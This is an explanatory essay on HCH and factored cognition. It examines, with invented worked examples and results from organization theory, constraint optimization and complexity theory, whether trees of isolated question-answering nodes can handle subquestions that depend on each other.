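# Can a tree of isolated questions handle subquestions that depend on each other? HCH, factored cognition and interdependence theory

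## What are HCH, factored cognition and reciprocal interdependence?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A person receives a question and may consult copies of herself before she answers, and each copy may consult further copies, without limit. Factored cognition is the research programme that studies how far this works with finite resources. Researchers test whether many small contributions from people or model calls, each made without access to the whole task, can together solve a hard problem.

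HCH and factored cognition both depend on splitting a question into subquestions, which is easy when the subquestions have little to do with one another. Organization theorists, who study how firms and agencies divide their work, use the term "reciprocal interdependence" for the harder case in which two parts each need the other's result. If a tree of isolated questions cannot handle that case, it may be unable to do much ordinary planning and design.

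### From one person to a tree of copies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave HCH its name in January 2016. His definition starts with a person who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as that person would answer it if she had the machine. Unfold this once and the machine becomes a copy of the person with a machine of her own; unfold it again and there is a copy behind the copy. If H(q, M) stands for the answer that the person gives to question q with the help of machine M, then HCH is the machine for which

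HCH(q) = H(q, HCH).

Nobody can build HCH, since it requires perfect imitation and unlimited copies. Christiano wanted an exact way to specify what a person would judge after receiving all the help she could use. Systems that can be built can approximateHCH, for instance by replacing the perfect imitation with a trained model's prediction of what the person would say.

Ought, a non-profit research organization, took up the finite version in *Factored Cognition*, which begins with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, she can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy has 15 minutes by her own clock but runs so fast that her answer arrives at once. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the scheme contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.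 One more level brings the total to roughly 250,000 hours. Ought asks which tasks stay out of reach no matter how many times the step is repeated.

The result is a question tree. Each node is one question together with the person or model call that answers it. The root questioner is the top node, which receives the original question and gives the final answer. A node is context-free if it sees only its own question and the answers to its own subquestions. Ought describes the contributions as "small and mostly context-free", where "mostly" allows some additional context, which later designs use.

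### A tree for 351 × 5019

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small worked example. The root questioner sees a workspace with the question "What is 351 * 5019?", an empty body for subquestions, and an empty space for the reply. She cannot or does not want to do the whole multiplication at once, so she asks subquestions about parts of it.

```
root:           351 × 5019                 → 1761669
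 ├─ helper 1:   300 × 5019                 → 1505700
 ├─ helper 2:   50 × 5019                  → 250950
 └─ helper 3:   1505700 + 250950 + 5019    → 1761669
```

A separate instance of the person answers each subquestion, in a workspace with the same structure. The one who receives "What is 300 * 5019?" doesn't know that the root question involves 351. She could split her own question again, by asking for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros to the answer, and the root questioner wouldn't know. The answers 1505700 and 250950 then appear in the root questioner's workspace. The root questioner sends a third question asking for the sum of these two numbers and 5019 (which is 1 × 5019, and needed no helper). When 1761669 comes back, she gives it as her reply.

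Information in this tree moved only between parents and children. The node that did the addition used the results of the two multiplication nodes, but it got them from the root, as plain numbers in its question. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on question decomposition in language models, formalizes this structure. Each question template is an operation with many inputs and one output, and two operations are composed by substituting a sub-answer into the question above it, so the formalism does not allow arrows between sister nodes.

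A real system can make only a finite number of calls. Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to the person, and proposes that each node have a budget of calls and pass part of it on with every subquestion. HCH is the limiting case in which n is unbounded. In the plain version, called weak HCH, each call answers once and keeps no memory. Strong HCH, a later extension, lets a node ask the same helper follow-up questions.

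### Why each node sees so little

Capable workers are given little context for reasons that have more to do with machine learning than with good management. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* makes three simplifying assumptions about the workers. They are well motivated, so incentives are not a problem. Each is available for a short time, say 15 minutes, then leaves for good. All have the same background knowledge. Under these assumptions, one can treat a worker as a function that takes in a string of text, returns a string of text, and retains nothing between calls. How to organize thinking then becomes an algorithmic question of which compositions of this function solve tasks that a single call cannot.

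A model can learn a function of this kind. An expert who thinks about a problem for two weeks builds up impressions and half-formed ideas that her final report doesn't record. If she has 15 minutes and sees only a short question and a few answers, a record of what she saw and did is nearly complete. Ought argues that explicit actions in narrow contexts are the only concrete way it knows to turn deliberation into training data. A model can imitate these small steps, and the same model can then run at every node of a tree much larger than people could staff.

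Christiano had this use in mind when he proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method for training AI on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate. A person who can call a fast model several times forms, together with the model, a slower system that performs better than the model alone. Developers train the model to reproduce this system's answers, give the improved model back to the person, and repeat. The loop is meant for tasks an expert can decompose but not solve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) tested it and found that the model learned almost as quickly as with ordinary training on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Ought acknowledges that IDA can work only if long problem-solving breaks down into small, mostly context-free steps.

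Isolation also makes the work easier to check. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems that people train end to end and judge by the final result. In a context-free tree, a reviewer can check one step by reading the question and the answers below it, because the worker saw nothing else. Isolation also keeps each worker's job simple. In the taxonomy, each worker is in effect told to return whatever is most helpful to the one who asked. It would be much less clear what "helpful" meant if a node could also affect distant parts of the tree without going through its parent.

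Ought warns in its taxonomy that, as the tree grows, this may cause the computation to break down for non-local reasons. Every worker does her best with what she sees and no single action looks like a mistake, but the failure goes unnoticed because no one can see the whole computation. Ought's warning does not specify which tasks would produce such failures, but organization theory offers a candidate.

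### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

Ought mentions that the problem of getting good work out of many people subsumes "much of organization design", and then makes it tractable with the three assumptions above. Those assumptions remove bad incentives, long careers and differences in background, but one piece of work can still depend on another. James D. Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology at Indiana University, wrote about that dependence in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. Staudenmayer (1997), in *Managing Multiple Interdependencies in Large Scale Software Development Projects*, describes Thompson's three kinds of interdependence and the way of coordinating that matches each.

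Pooled interdependence is the loosest kind. Each part contributes separately to the whole and doesn't deal directly with the others, though all of them suffer if one fails badly enough. Thompson's example is a large company with separate product divisions. Another is an election count in which each team counts the ballots of one district. In the tree above, 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 are related this way. Thompson matched pooled interdependence with standardization, meaning rules that keep each part's work compatible with the rest. The counting teams need a common rule on spoiled ballots, while the two products only need to be written as ordinary decimal numbers.

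In sequential interdependence, the output of one part is an input to another, but not the reverse. Production departments in a factory work like this, and so do the electrician and the plasterer in a new house. In the multiplication tree, the addition depends sequentially on both products, because nobody can write the addition question until the products are known. The matching form of coordination is planning, in which someone works out a schedule and the parts follow it. The root questioner did this when she asked for the products first and the sum afterwards.

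Interdependence is reciprocal when each part's output becomes an input for the other. Thompson's example is research and manufacturing during the development of a new product, where the design determines what the factory has to make and the factory's limits lead to changes in the design. In a question tree, a parent with a conference to plan might ask one node "Which venue should we book?" and another "Which month should we hold it in?", although the available venues differ from month to month and the best month depends on the venue. Engineers who study design projects call two tasks coupled when each needs information from the other, as Staudenmayer reports. The venue and month questions are coupled subquestions in this sense.

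Thompson prescribed mutual adjustment for reciprocal interdependence, in which the parts pass each other new information as they work. A schedule is not enough, because the tasks cannot be put in order. Thompson saw the three kinds of interdependence as increasingly difficult to coordinate. With pooled interdependence, each part can proceed almost regardless of the others. With sequential interdependence, an early step may depart from the plan and force later steps to change. With reciprocal interdependence, such departures and changes are normal.

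*Coordination*, a 2017 encyclopedia article by Rice, Zackrison and Seibold, defines mutual adjustment as something that happens within the group, during the action. It counts directions from someone outside the group as a different mechanism, even if the messages are much the same. By this definition, a parent in a tree who reads two answers and sends out corrected questions is coordinating her children, but the children are not adjusting to each other.

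Thompson also drew conclusions about which positions to group together, which Nickols (2019) lists in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*. Organizations that want to minimize the effort of coordination first place reciprocally interdependent positions together in a small local group with some autonomy. Next, they group sequentially interdependent positions. They group similar positions together and rely on standard rules only where neither kind of interdependence is present. A context-free tree instead puts every subquestion alone in its own node, whatever its ties to the others.

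Scholars have disputed parts of Thompson's scheme, but it remains the common reference point. In *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) reviewed 236 articles and several dozen books and found that the field's predominant definition of interdependence still dates from the 1960s. Their account of classic organization design agrees with Thompson that rules and procedures are enough for pooled work, while reciprocal work needs feedback or mutual adjustment.

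### Linked facts and linked choices

Two questions can seem to depend on each other's answers in two different ways, and only one of these ways should concern the designer of a question tree.

Suppose a historian has two undated letters, each of which mentions the other's subject. "When was the first letter written?" and "When was the second letter written?" are linked because a date for either would narrow down the other. But the link only affects how the dates are found, since each letter has a true date that doesn't change with what anyone concludes about the other. A node that works on one letter alone lacks a useful clue and may have to work harder, perhaps with subquestions about the paper or the postal route. If both nodes get the right date, their answers will be consistent without coordination, because two true statements cannot contradict each other. More skill and more subquestions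 at each node bring the whole answer closer to correct.

The conference is different. Say there are two venues and two months, and the parent would score the four combinations like this:

| | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour hall | 7 | 0 (a trade fair has the hall) |
| University | 0 (term time, no free rooms) | 8 |

The node with the venue question compares the buildings and recommends the harbour hall because it is larger and cheaper. The node with the month question finds that more of the speakers are free in June. Both answers are sensible on their own, but the parent cannot combine them because an exhibition occupies the harbour hall in June. Better workers would not obviously help. "Which venue is best?" has no answer until someone chooses the month, so there is no correct answer for the two nodes to reach separately.

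Let Q(v, m) be the value of the plan with venue v and month m. If Q is a sum f(v) + g(m), the best venue is the same in every month, two isolated nodes can each maximize their own term, and the interdependence is pooled. If the best venue changes with the month but the best month is the same for every venue, the choices are sequential, and the parent should ask about the month first. If the best venue changes with the month and the best month changes with the venue, the choices are coupled. The choices in the table are coupled because the hall is the best venue in March and the university is the best in June, while March is the best month for the hall and June is the best for the university.

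Trial and error is also harder in the coupled case. *The Dual Challenge* (2023), a paper on learning in organizations, describes a product design team in which each member looks for the best version of one module. How well a module performs depends on what the other members are trying at the same time, so each member's feedback partly reflects their changes. A designer whose module does worse cannot tell from that alone whether her last change was a bad one.

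Some linked choices can be made without communication, though. *Organization design* (2012) separates interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the agents who carry them out, and argues that even agents who depend on each other need not exchange any information. The paper emphasizes predictive knowledge, or whether one agent has to be able to predict what another will do. Two drivers who meet on a country road can each choose a side without communicating because both know the local rule. Some subquestions are surely like that. For example, a node that has to pick a date format can guess what the rest of the tree will use. This doesn't work for the venue and the month, because the person who compares buildings has no convention to help her predict which month her unseen colleague will prefer.

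Thompson's remedy for choices of that sort is for the two to talk while they work. They cannot do this in weak HCH, because neither node knows the other exists and each answers only once. The parent is the first to see both answers, and by then the work is finished. A channel between the nodes would make mutual adjustment possible, but their answers would no longer depend only on their own questions and the answers to their subquestions. Each step was easy to record, imitate and check because it had only those inputs.

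## What can a plain question tree do with two questions that need each other's answer?

In weak HCH the parent cannot put her two helpers in touch with each other. She does write their questions, though, and she decides the order in which to ask them and can ask more once she has read the answers. A smaller version of the conference problem shows how far this gets her. The example is invented, as are the other worked examples below. An organizer has to pick one of two venues and one of two dates for a meeting. Venue 1 is closed on date 2 and venue 2 is closed on date 1, so only two of the four plans are worth anything:

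| | Date 1 | Date 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venue 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Venue 2 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the parent asks one node "Which venue is best?" and another "Which date is best?" The first picks venue 1 because it is cheaper, and the second picks date 2 because more people are free then. As with the conference, each answer is sensible on its own, but the two are incompatible, so the parent's plan is worth 0.

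If each node's question included the whole table, each node could find the plan worth 10 and report its own half, and the halves would match. But both nodes would then have solved the entire problem, so splitting it would save no work. If both good plans were worth 10, the halves might not match, since one node might choose the plan with venue 1 and the other the plan with date 2.

### Why the nodes cannot simply ask for each other's answer

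The person at the venue node could ask the subquestion "Which date is best?" before answering. The person who receives it reasons the same way and asks for the venue.

```
Which venue is best?
 └─ Which date is best?
     └─ Which venue is best?
         └─ Which date is best?
             └─ ...
```

The two questions keep calling each other without end. The definition of HCH, HCH(q) = H(q, HCH), doesn't determine their answers either. Write V for HCH's answer to the venue question and D for its answer to the date question. The definition requires only that V is the best venue for date D and that D is the best date for venue V. Venue 1 with date 1 meets both conditions, and so does venue 2 with date 2. Each pair is a fixed point, meaning a set of answers that stays the same when put back into the definition.

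In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader called cousin_it raised the general problem that HCH probably has many fixed points, some of which might be much worse than a second-best meeting. One example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH "isn't uniquely defined", even for a fully specified person, if the queries are not well-founded (if some chain of subquestions never ends). He added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

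Some circular questions have no solution. Say a host and her rival each choose one of two nights for a party. The host wants them to be on different nights and the rival wants them on the same night, so no pair of answers satisfies both. This can't happen when both nodes judge by the same table, because neither can improve on the best plan by changing only its own half.

Real systems stop the recursion by limiting the number of calls, but the result can be arbitrary. Suppose the root allows four further levels below each of its two questions. The bottom node cannot ask another question, so it falls back on its isolated preference, which is venue 1 or date 2. The chain below the venue question ends in another venue question. Its answer, venue 1, leads to date 1 one level up, then to venue 1 again, and so on up to the root. The chain below the date question ends in another date question and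 returns date 2. The root again has a plan worth 0. With five levels for each question, it gets venue 2 and date 1, also worth 0. With four levels for the venue question and five for the date question, the plan is worth 10. With five for the venue question and four for the date question, it is worth 6.

Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that each node pass down the whole chain of questions that led to it, so that someone further down can notice the loop. This makes the nodes less isolated, and noticing the loop doesn't by itself produce an answer. A third commenter, Richard_Kennaway, proposed a rule that prevents the loop. Under this rule, a person should only ask the machine questions that are "smaller" than her own in some well-ordered sense. "Which date is best if the venue is 1?" is smaller than "Which plan is best?" because one choice has already been made, but "Which date is best?"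 is no smaller than "Which venue is best?" The parent can write her questions in four ways that avoid a loop.

### Merging the questions

She can keep the two questions together as one. A single node receives "Which venue and date together make the best plan?", compares the four pairs and returns venue 1 with date 1. Larrosa, Morancho and Niso (2011), in *On the Practical use of Variable Elimination in Constraint Optimization Problems*, call this clustering. It replaces two variables with one whose options are all the pairs of their values. Thompson likewise advises grouping reciprocally interdependent positions together.

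The limit is how many plans one node can judge. If a person needs ten seconds to judge a plan, she can judge 90 plans in 15 minutes. That is enough for two questions with nine options each or four questions with three options each, since both make 81 plans. Five questions with three options each make 243 plans, which is too many.

Merging questions also tends to lead to more merging. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) surveys methods that a group of programs, each controlling one decision, can use to look for the best combination of decisions. In one of these methods, OptAPO, a program whose choice conflicts with a neighbour's becomes a mediator and solves their part of the problem centrally. If the solutions of overlapping groups still conflict, the mediators take in more decisions. OptAPO did better than a fully decentralized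 rival on simple problems, but in the worst case a single mediator ends up solving the whole problem. A parent who merges two questions whenever she finds a link between them could likewise end up giving her entire question to one child.

### Asking for conditional answers

The parent can also put the missing information into the question as a supposition. She asks "What is the best date if the venue is 1, and how good is the plan?" and gets date 1, worth 10. She asks the same about venue 2 and gets date 2, worth 6, so she chooses venue 1 and date 1.

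Both nodes stay context-free, and neither has to predict the other's answer or know which venue the organizer will choose. The parent needs a list of venues, which she can get from an earlier subquestion, and she has to know that the date depends on the venue. She also has to ask for the value along with the date, because the answers "date 1" and "date 2" alone would leave her with two consistent plans and no way to choose between them.

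Engineers have a looser version of this method called set-based design. As *Toyota’s Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (MIT Sloan Management Review) describes it, each group begins with a broad set of possible solutions and gradually narrows it, instead of committing to one design and repairing it later. Drogosz (2018), in *Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, gives the example of two people who need a time to meet. They get nowhere by trading single proposals, but when one lists all her free hours, the other picks one at once. Lists are enough there because each person's free hours don't depend on the other's, and they only have to choose the same hour. In the venue example, both nodes would list both of their options, and the parent would again have four possible pairs. She needs to know which date goes with which venue, and a conditional answer includes that.

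The drawback is the number of conditions. If there are m questions with k options each, and every question may affect every other, there are k^m combinations. Ten questions with three options each have 3^10 = 59,049. A tree can work through these without any node having to compare more than three answers. The root tries each option for one question and passes each case down, and the nodes below do the same with the next question. Larrosa and colleagues describe the same procedure as the standard way to search such problems by computer. Running it depth-first takes little memory, but in the worst case the program has to explore the whole search tree.

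Most problems have fewer links than that. For example, a lecture tour might visit ten towns in a fixed order, with a choice of three halls in each. Every hall has a rent, and the only connection between towns is the cost of moving the equipment from one hall to the next. The root, which chooses the hall in town 1, asks one subquestion: "For each of the three halls in town 1, what is the cheapest way to finish the tour?" The node that receives it asks the same about the halls in town 2, and so on down to the node for town 10.

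That last node compares the three halls in town 10 for each of the three halls in town 9. It makes nine comparisons and returns a table with three rows. The node above uses the table to do the same for town 9 and needs no other information about town 10. Nine nodes consider nine combinations each and the root chooses among three options, for a total of 84, compared with 59,049 for full enumeration.

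The tour needs few calls only because each node asks for the whole table at once. If each node instead asked separately about every hall ("What is the cheapest way to finish from hall A?"), it would make three calls, each of those would make three more, and the tree would be back at 59,049 combinations. The isolated nodes would answer the same questions over and over. Vaniver points out in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches.

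Treewidth is the general measure of how tangled the links between questions are. Suppose someone draws a dot for every question and a line between any two that affect each other directly, then removes the questions one at a time. For each question removed, they write a table of its best answer for every combination of answers to the remaining questions it is linked to. Those remaining questions then count as linked to each other, because they share a table. The width of a removal order is the largest number of questions that any one table depends on, and the treewidth w is the smallest width that any order achieves.

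A chain has treewidth 1. If the equipment also has to return from town 10 to town 1, the chain becomes a ring with treewidth 2. If all ten questions affect each other directly, the treewidth is 9. Dechter (2013) showed in *Bucket elimination* that, for a broad family of problems, the work this procedure takes grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of questions. *Finding Still Lifes with Memetic/Exact Hybrid Algorithms* (2008) puts the number of table entries at about m·k^(w+1) for m questions with k options each and treewidth w. With ten questions and three options each, the chain needs at most 90 entries and the ring 270, while ten questions that are all linked to each other take as much work as full enumeration.

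Asking questions in a bad order can lose the savings that a good structure allows. Suppose nine decisions about a meeting each depend only on the venue. If the parent asks for the best caterer, date and so on for each of three venues, she needs 84 comparisons again. If she instead asks for the best venue for each combination of the other nine decisions, she needs all 59,049. In an example of Dechter's with six variables, reversing the order raises the width from 2 to 3. So somebody near the top of the tree has to know roughly which questions affect which before anyone has answered them.

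Fioretto and colleagues describe DPOP, a method that arranges decisions in a tree much like the one for the tour. Any two decisions that affect each other directly must lie on the same branch, one above the other. Tables of best values travel up the tree, and then the final choices travel back down. A plain question tree can copy the upward step, but its nodes are finished once they reply, so each row of a table must also list the choices that produced its value. The rule about branches also applies to question trees. A parent who makes the venue and the date sister questions puts linked decisions on different branches. The conditional question fixes this by moving the date beneath the venue.

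The reduction in work can be very large in practice. Larrosa and colleagues looked for the densest stable patterns in the game of life, where the state of each cell on a square grid depends on its neighbours. An earlier search method took about eight days to solve the 15 × 15 board. They merged cells into rows, eliminated variables with tables, and tried out fixed values where the tables would have grown too big. This solved the same board in one minute, and also solved the 20 × 20 board, which earlier methods could not. Newer hardware may explain part of the gain, but hardly a factor of more than ten thousand. However, their program was given the exact rule that connects the cells. A person who writes conditional questions about a conference has to guess where the links are, and her answers will be estimates.

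### Fixing one answer first

A simpler option is to settle one question and fit the other to it. Ought's *Amplification Revisited*, a chapter in a programming tutorial, switches from parallel to sequential subquestions so that later ones can depend on the results of earlier ones. This is enough for sequential interdependence, but when the subquestions are coupled, the outcome depends on which one the parent settles first.

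If she asks for the venue first, the node picks venue 1. She then asks for the best date at venue 1, and the plan is worth 10. If she starts with the date, she gets date 2, then venue 2, and a plan worth 6. The method takes one question per decision, so ten decisions with three options each take about 30 comparisons, however much the decisions depend on each other. But the loss has no limit, because if the better plan were worth 1,000, a parent who started with the date would still end up with 6.

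Car makers face this problem too. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, it is common to settle quickly on one design and modify it until it meets the objectives. This works well unless the starting point is wrong, in which case the revisions take a long time and may still produce an inferior design. In *Front-Load Your Design Process By Using Set-Based Design*, Liker (2021) recalls interviews at American car companies in the 1990s, where engineers kept fixing a design until time ran out and then launched what they had. Toyota explored more alternatives before committing and still developed cars faster. This is weaker evidence for delaying commitment than it may seem, because Liker and his colleague Alan Ward went to Japan to look for examples of a theory Ward already held. They found none at Mazda or Nissan and one at Toyota, which was unusual in many other ways.

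The parent can reduce the risk by changing the question. A node asked "Which venue is best?" may just compare rooms. A node asked "Which venue allows the best plan, if we can choose the date afterwards?" has to consider dates too, and it should answer venue 1. It will probably ask conditional questions of its own, so the tree still has to answer them, but one level further down.

She can also keep the first plan as a benchmark and look for a better one. Computer searches often abandon a branch as soon as they can show that nothing in it beats the best solution so far. If her first plan is worth 10, the organizer could ask "Can any plan with venue 2 be worth more than 10?" If a node can rule this out from the size of the room alone, she never has to ask about dates at venue 2. How much work this saves depends on how easily nodes can find such bounds, and in the worst case she still has to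 try everything.

### Repeating in rounds

The parent can also treat the answers as drafts. She puts the current date into a new venue question, puts the new venue into a new date question, and repeats. Ought lists a simple form of this called "iteration", in which each worker receives the task and the previous partial answer and can leave notes for the next worker. Weak HCH allows this because every round uses new calls. But no worker can revise her own answer, as a helper in strong HCH can. The worker who gets the venue question in round 2 sees the reasons for the round 1 venue only if someone wrote them down and the parent passed them on.

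Rounds suit quantities that influence each other weakly. Suppose a vehicle's frame has to weigh 10 units plus half the weight of the engine, and the engine has to weigh 4 units plus 0.4 times the weight of the frame. If x is the frame and y is the engine, then

x = 10 + 0.5y and y = 4 + 0.4x.

The parent starts with an engine weight of 0. In each round, she asks for the frame that suits the latest engine, then for the engine that suits the new frame.

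| Round | Frame x | Engine y | Error in y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.92 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 14.96 | 9.984 | 0.016 |

The answers settle at x = 15 and y = 10. An error in y causes an error half as large in x, which causes an error 0.4 times as large in the next y, so each round multiplies the error by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. After four rounds, or eight questions, she has nearly exact answers to both. If she asked both questions at the same time, each using the previous round's answers, the same fivefold reduction in error would take two rounds instead of one.

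This procedure can fail when the influence is stronger. With x = 10 + 2y and y = 4 + x, it gives engine weights of 14, 42, 98 and 210. The only solution is x = −18 and y = −14, so no such vehicle exists, and each round doubles the distance from that solution. A parent who saw the weights grow might guess that the design is impossible, but the procedure can also diverge when a sensible solution exists. The equations x = 30 − 2y and y = x have the solution x = y = 10, yet starting from y = 9, the rounds move further from it, giving 12, 6, 18 and then −6. A single node that saw both equations could solve them in a minute.

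More questions can have the same effect as stronger links. If every part of a machine depends on each of the others with a coefficient of 0.2, and all the nodes revise at once, each revision multiplies a shared error by 0.2 times the number of other parts. With five parts this factor is 0.8 and the answers settle, but with seven it is 1.2 and they diverge.

Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, studied a mathematical model of a design project divided into interdependent components. Even when the components were simple, the project as a whole could oscillate or drift towards designs that performed badly. The remedies they derive include dividing the project into more independent modules, communicating changes immediately, and exchanging preliminary information. A parent in a plain tree can redraw the split and pass on preliminary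 answers between rounds, but she can't have the nodes communicate with each other immediately.

Choices between separate options can't improve by small steps. This can create another problem when the two isolated nodes start from their mismatched plan and both revise at the same time.

| Round | Current plan | Best venue for that date | Best date for that venue | Value of the new plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
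| 1 | venue 1, date 2 | venue 2 | date 1 | 0 |
| 2 | venue 2, date 1 | venue 1 | date 2 | 0 |
| 3 | venue 1, date 2 | venue 2 | date 1 | 0 |

Each node answers its question correctly every time, but the plan alternates forever between two worthless pairs. The budgeted recursion kept returning mismatched plans for the same reason, because its levels repeat these rounds in reverse.

Letting only one answer change at a time stops the swapping. Fioretto and colleagues describe a rule called MGM that does this. Each participant calculates how much it could gain by changing, and only the one with the largest gain among its neighbours changes. At venue 1 and date 2, changing the venue would gain 6 and changing the date would gain 10, so the date changes and the plan is worth 10. A parent in a plain tree can apply this rule if she asks each node for its gain as well as its answer.

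But MGM doesn't guarantee that the final result will be good. Suppose the rounds begin at venue 2 and date 2. Switching either the venue or the date alone would lower the value from 6 to 0, so both nodes keep their answers in every round and the plan stays at 6. To reach 10, the parent has to change both at once, which means asking a merged question. The survey describes methods that make joint changes within small groups and stop only when no group of a given size can improve the result. Larger groups give better guarantees but take more work. A parent could also restart the rounds from every venue and keep the best result, but in this example that is just another way of asking for conditional answers.

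The parent can easily catch a mismatched plan by asking one more question, such as "Is venue 1 open on date 2?" The plan worth 6 is harder to detect because it passes every check of that sort. The venue and date suit each other, and both nodes will correctly confirm that their answer is the best one given the other. Ought warned about this kind of unnoticed failure.

### Which couplings a plain tree can handle

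A plain tree can handle some reciprocal interdependence. Two coupled subquestions with a handful of options each take little work, whether the parent merges them or asks for conditional answers. Long lists of decisions also take little work if the links form something like a chain, or if they all run through one decision that the parent can hold fixed. Quantities that affect each other weakly settle in a few rounds.

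Finding the best combination of answers to many densely linked questions can take a lot of computation. Twenty questions with three options each, all linked to one another, have about 3.5 billion combinations, while a chain of the same length needs at most 180 table entries. Fioretto and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a method that is both exact and fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. The same limit applies to any organization facing this problem, including one that coordinates by constant discussion (Thompson's mutual adjustment), and its members presumably settle for a plan that is good enough. A plain tree with a limited number of calls has to settle too, which it can do by fixing some answers early or stopping after a few rounds. HCH itself doesn't have to, because its calls are unlimited, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* offers a proof that such trees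 can carry out exponentially long computations.

The couplings that a plain tree can't handle are those that the parent can't put into a question. She may not know that two subquestions affect each other, and then she has no reason to merge them, make one conditional on the other, or plan a second round. Checking the answers for a mismatch may reveal the link later, but not if they fit together into an inferior plan. She may also be unable to list the options in advance. "Which production line is best if we choose design A?" is a good question only once design A exists, and in Thompson's example of research and manufacturing there is no finished design to start from. The condition may also be too long. If the date depended on a 300-page venue contract, nobody could read the question in 15 minutes.

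## How much can a plain tree compute in principle, and does that answer the worry?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proved that weak HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Many of those problems have parts that depend on one another, yet the nodes in the proof stay isolated. So dependence between parts does not by itself put a problem beyond a plain tree. But the proof allows an astronomical number of calls, and the people in its tree only follow a program, which they need not understand.

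### What it means to "access" a class of problems

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, which is the usual rough test of whether a problem is tractable. EXP also contains problems whose time grows like 2^n, or even like 2 raised to a power of n, such as deciding whether a player can force a win from a given Go position on a board of any size. PSPACE, which limits memory to a power of n but doesn't directly limit time, lies somewhere between P and EXP.

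*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced measuring alignment proposals against these complexity classes. In debate, two AI agents argue about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the judge and both agents play perfectly, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

Hubinger treats HCH in the same way, representing the person as a polynomial-time algorithm that can put questions to a model. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the person has a strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly. For weak HCH, an optimal model is one that satisfies the definition HCH(q) = H(q, HCH).

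This person follows her strategy without error on inputs of any length, whereas real people make mistakes, and often the same ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error among its open problems because it threatens the correctness of debate's outputs, and a tree of copies of one person would seem at least as exposed. The model is just as idealized. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no polynomial-time model could be optimal for all of them. The definition also requires only that a suitable strategy exists, and finding the one in Hubinger's proof requires already having a program that solves the problem.

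### Simulating a computer with short questions

In Hubinger's strategy, the tree simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head over one cell, and an internal state. At each step, a fixed table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all.

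The root questioner picks a step number so large that the machine must have finished by then. She asks what state the machine is in at that step, and gives "yes" or "no" according to the answer. The person who receives a question about the state at step 20, say, asks about step 19:

```
State and symbol under the head at step 20?
 ├─ State and symbol under the head at step 19?
 ├─ Symbol one cell left of the head at step 19?
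 └─ Symbol one cell right of the head at step 19?
```

She looks up the first answer in the table of rules, which gives her the new state and the head's move. The symbol now under the head is the second answer if the head moved left, the third answer if it moved right, and the symbol the machine has just written if it stayed.

Questions about other cells work similarly. To find the symbol three cells to the right of the head at step 19, a node asks for the state and the symbol under the head at step 18, which determine how the head moved. If it moved right, the cell was four to the right of the head before the move, so the node asks for that symbol at step 18. For the cell the head has just left, the node works out the symbol from the rules. Every chain of questions ends at step 0, where the starting state and tape are known.

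Every question in this tree is short, because each node asks about only one cell of the tape at a time. The tape may have far more cells than anyone could read, but even cell number one trillion takes only 13 digits to write. In Hubinger's earlier proof, each node copied the whole tape into its question to the next node, so the tape had to fit into a question, and the proof reached only PSPACE.

This partly answers the difficulty about conditions that are too long to pass on. Nodes can recompute whichever piece they need of a long intermediate result. If the long object is part of the input, like a 300-page venue contract, recomputing doesn't help, because somebody needs access to the text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) make the same distinction in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. They proved the equivalent of Hubinger's theorem for language models that call themselves in isolated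 contexts. They also proved that such a system cannot go beyond EXP if each context can hold only a polynomial amount of text, even with more elaborate rules for managing the calls.

The tree has to be extremely deep to get that far, with about one level for each step of the computation. According to Yang and colleagues, recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve only problems that a single model could solve by repeatedly summarizing its own work in one context, which are again the problems in PSPACE. Ought's scheme with 250,000 hours of work had three levels of delegation, so the part of the theorem that goes beyond PSPACE has little bearing on trees that shallow.

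### How a loop becomes a chain

The machine's state and its tape are reciprocally interdependent, because what the machine writes depends on its state and its next state depends on the tape. Without step numbers, the questions "What is the state?" and "What is on the tape?" would call each other forever, like the venue and date questions. With a step number attached, each question depends only on questions with lower numbers, which are "smaller" in the sense that Kennaway's rule against loops requires.

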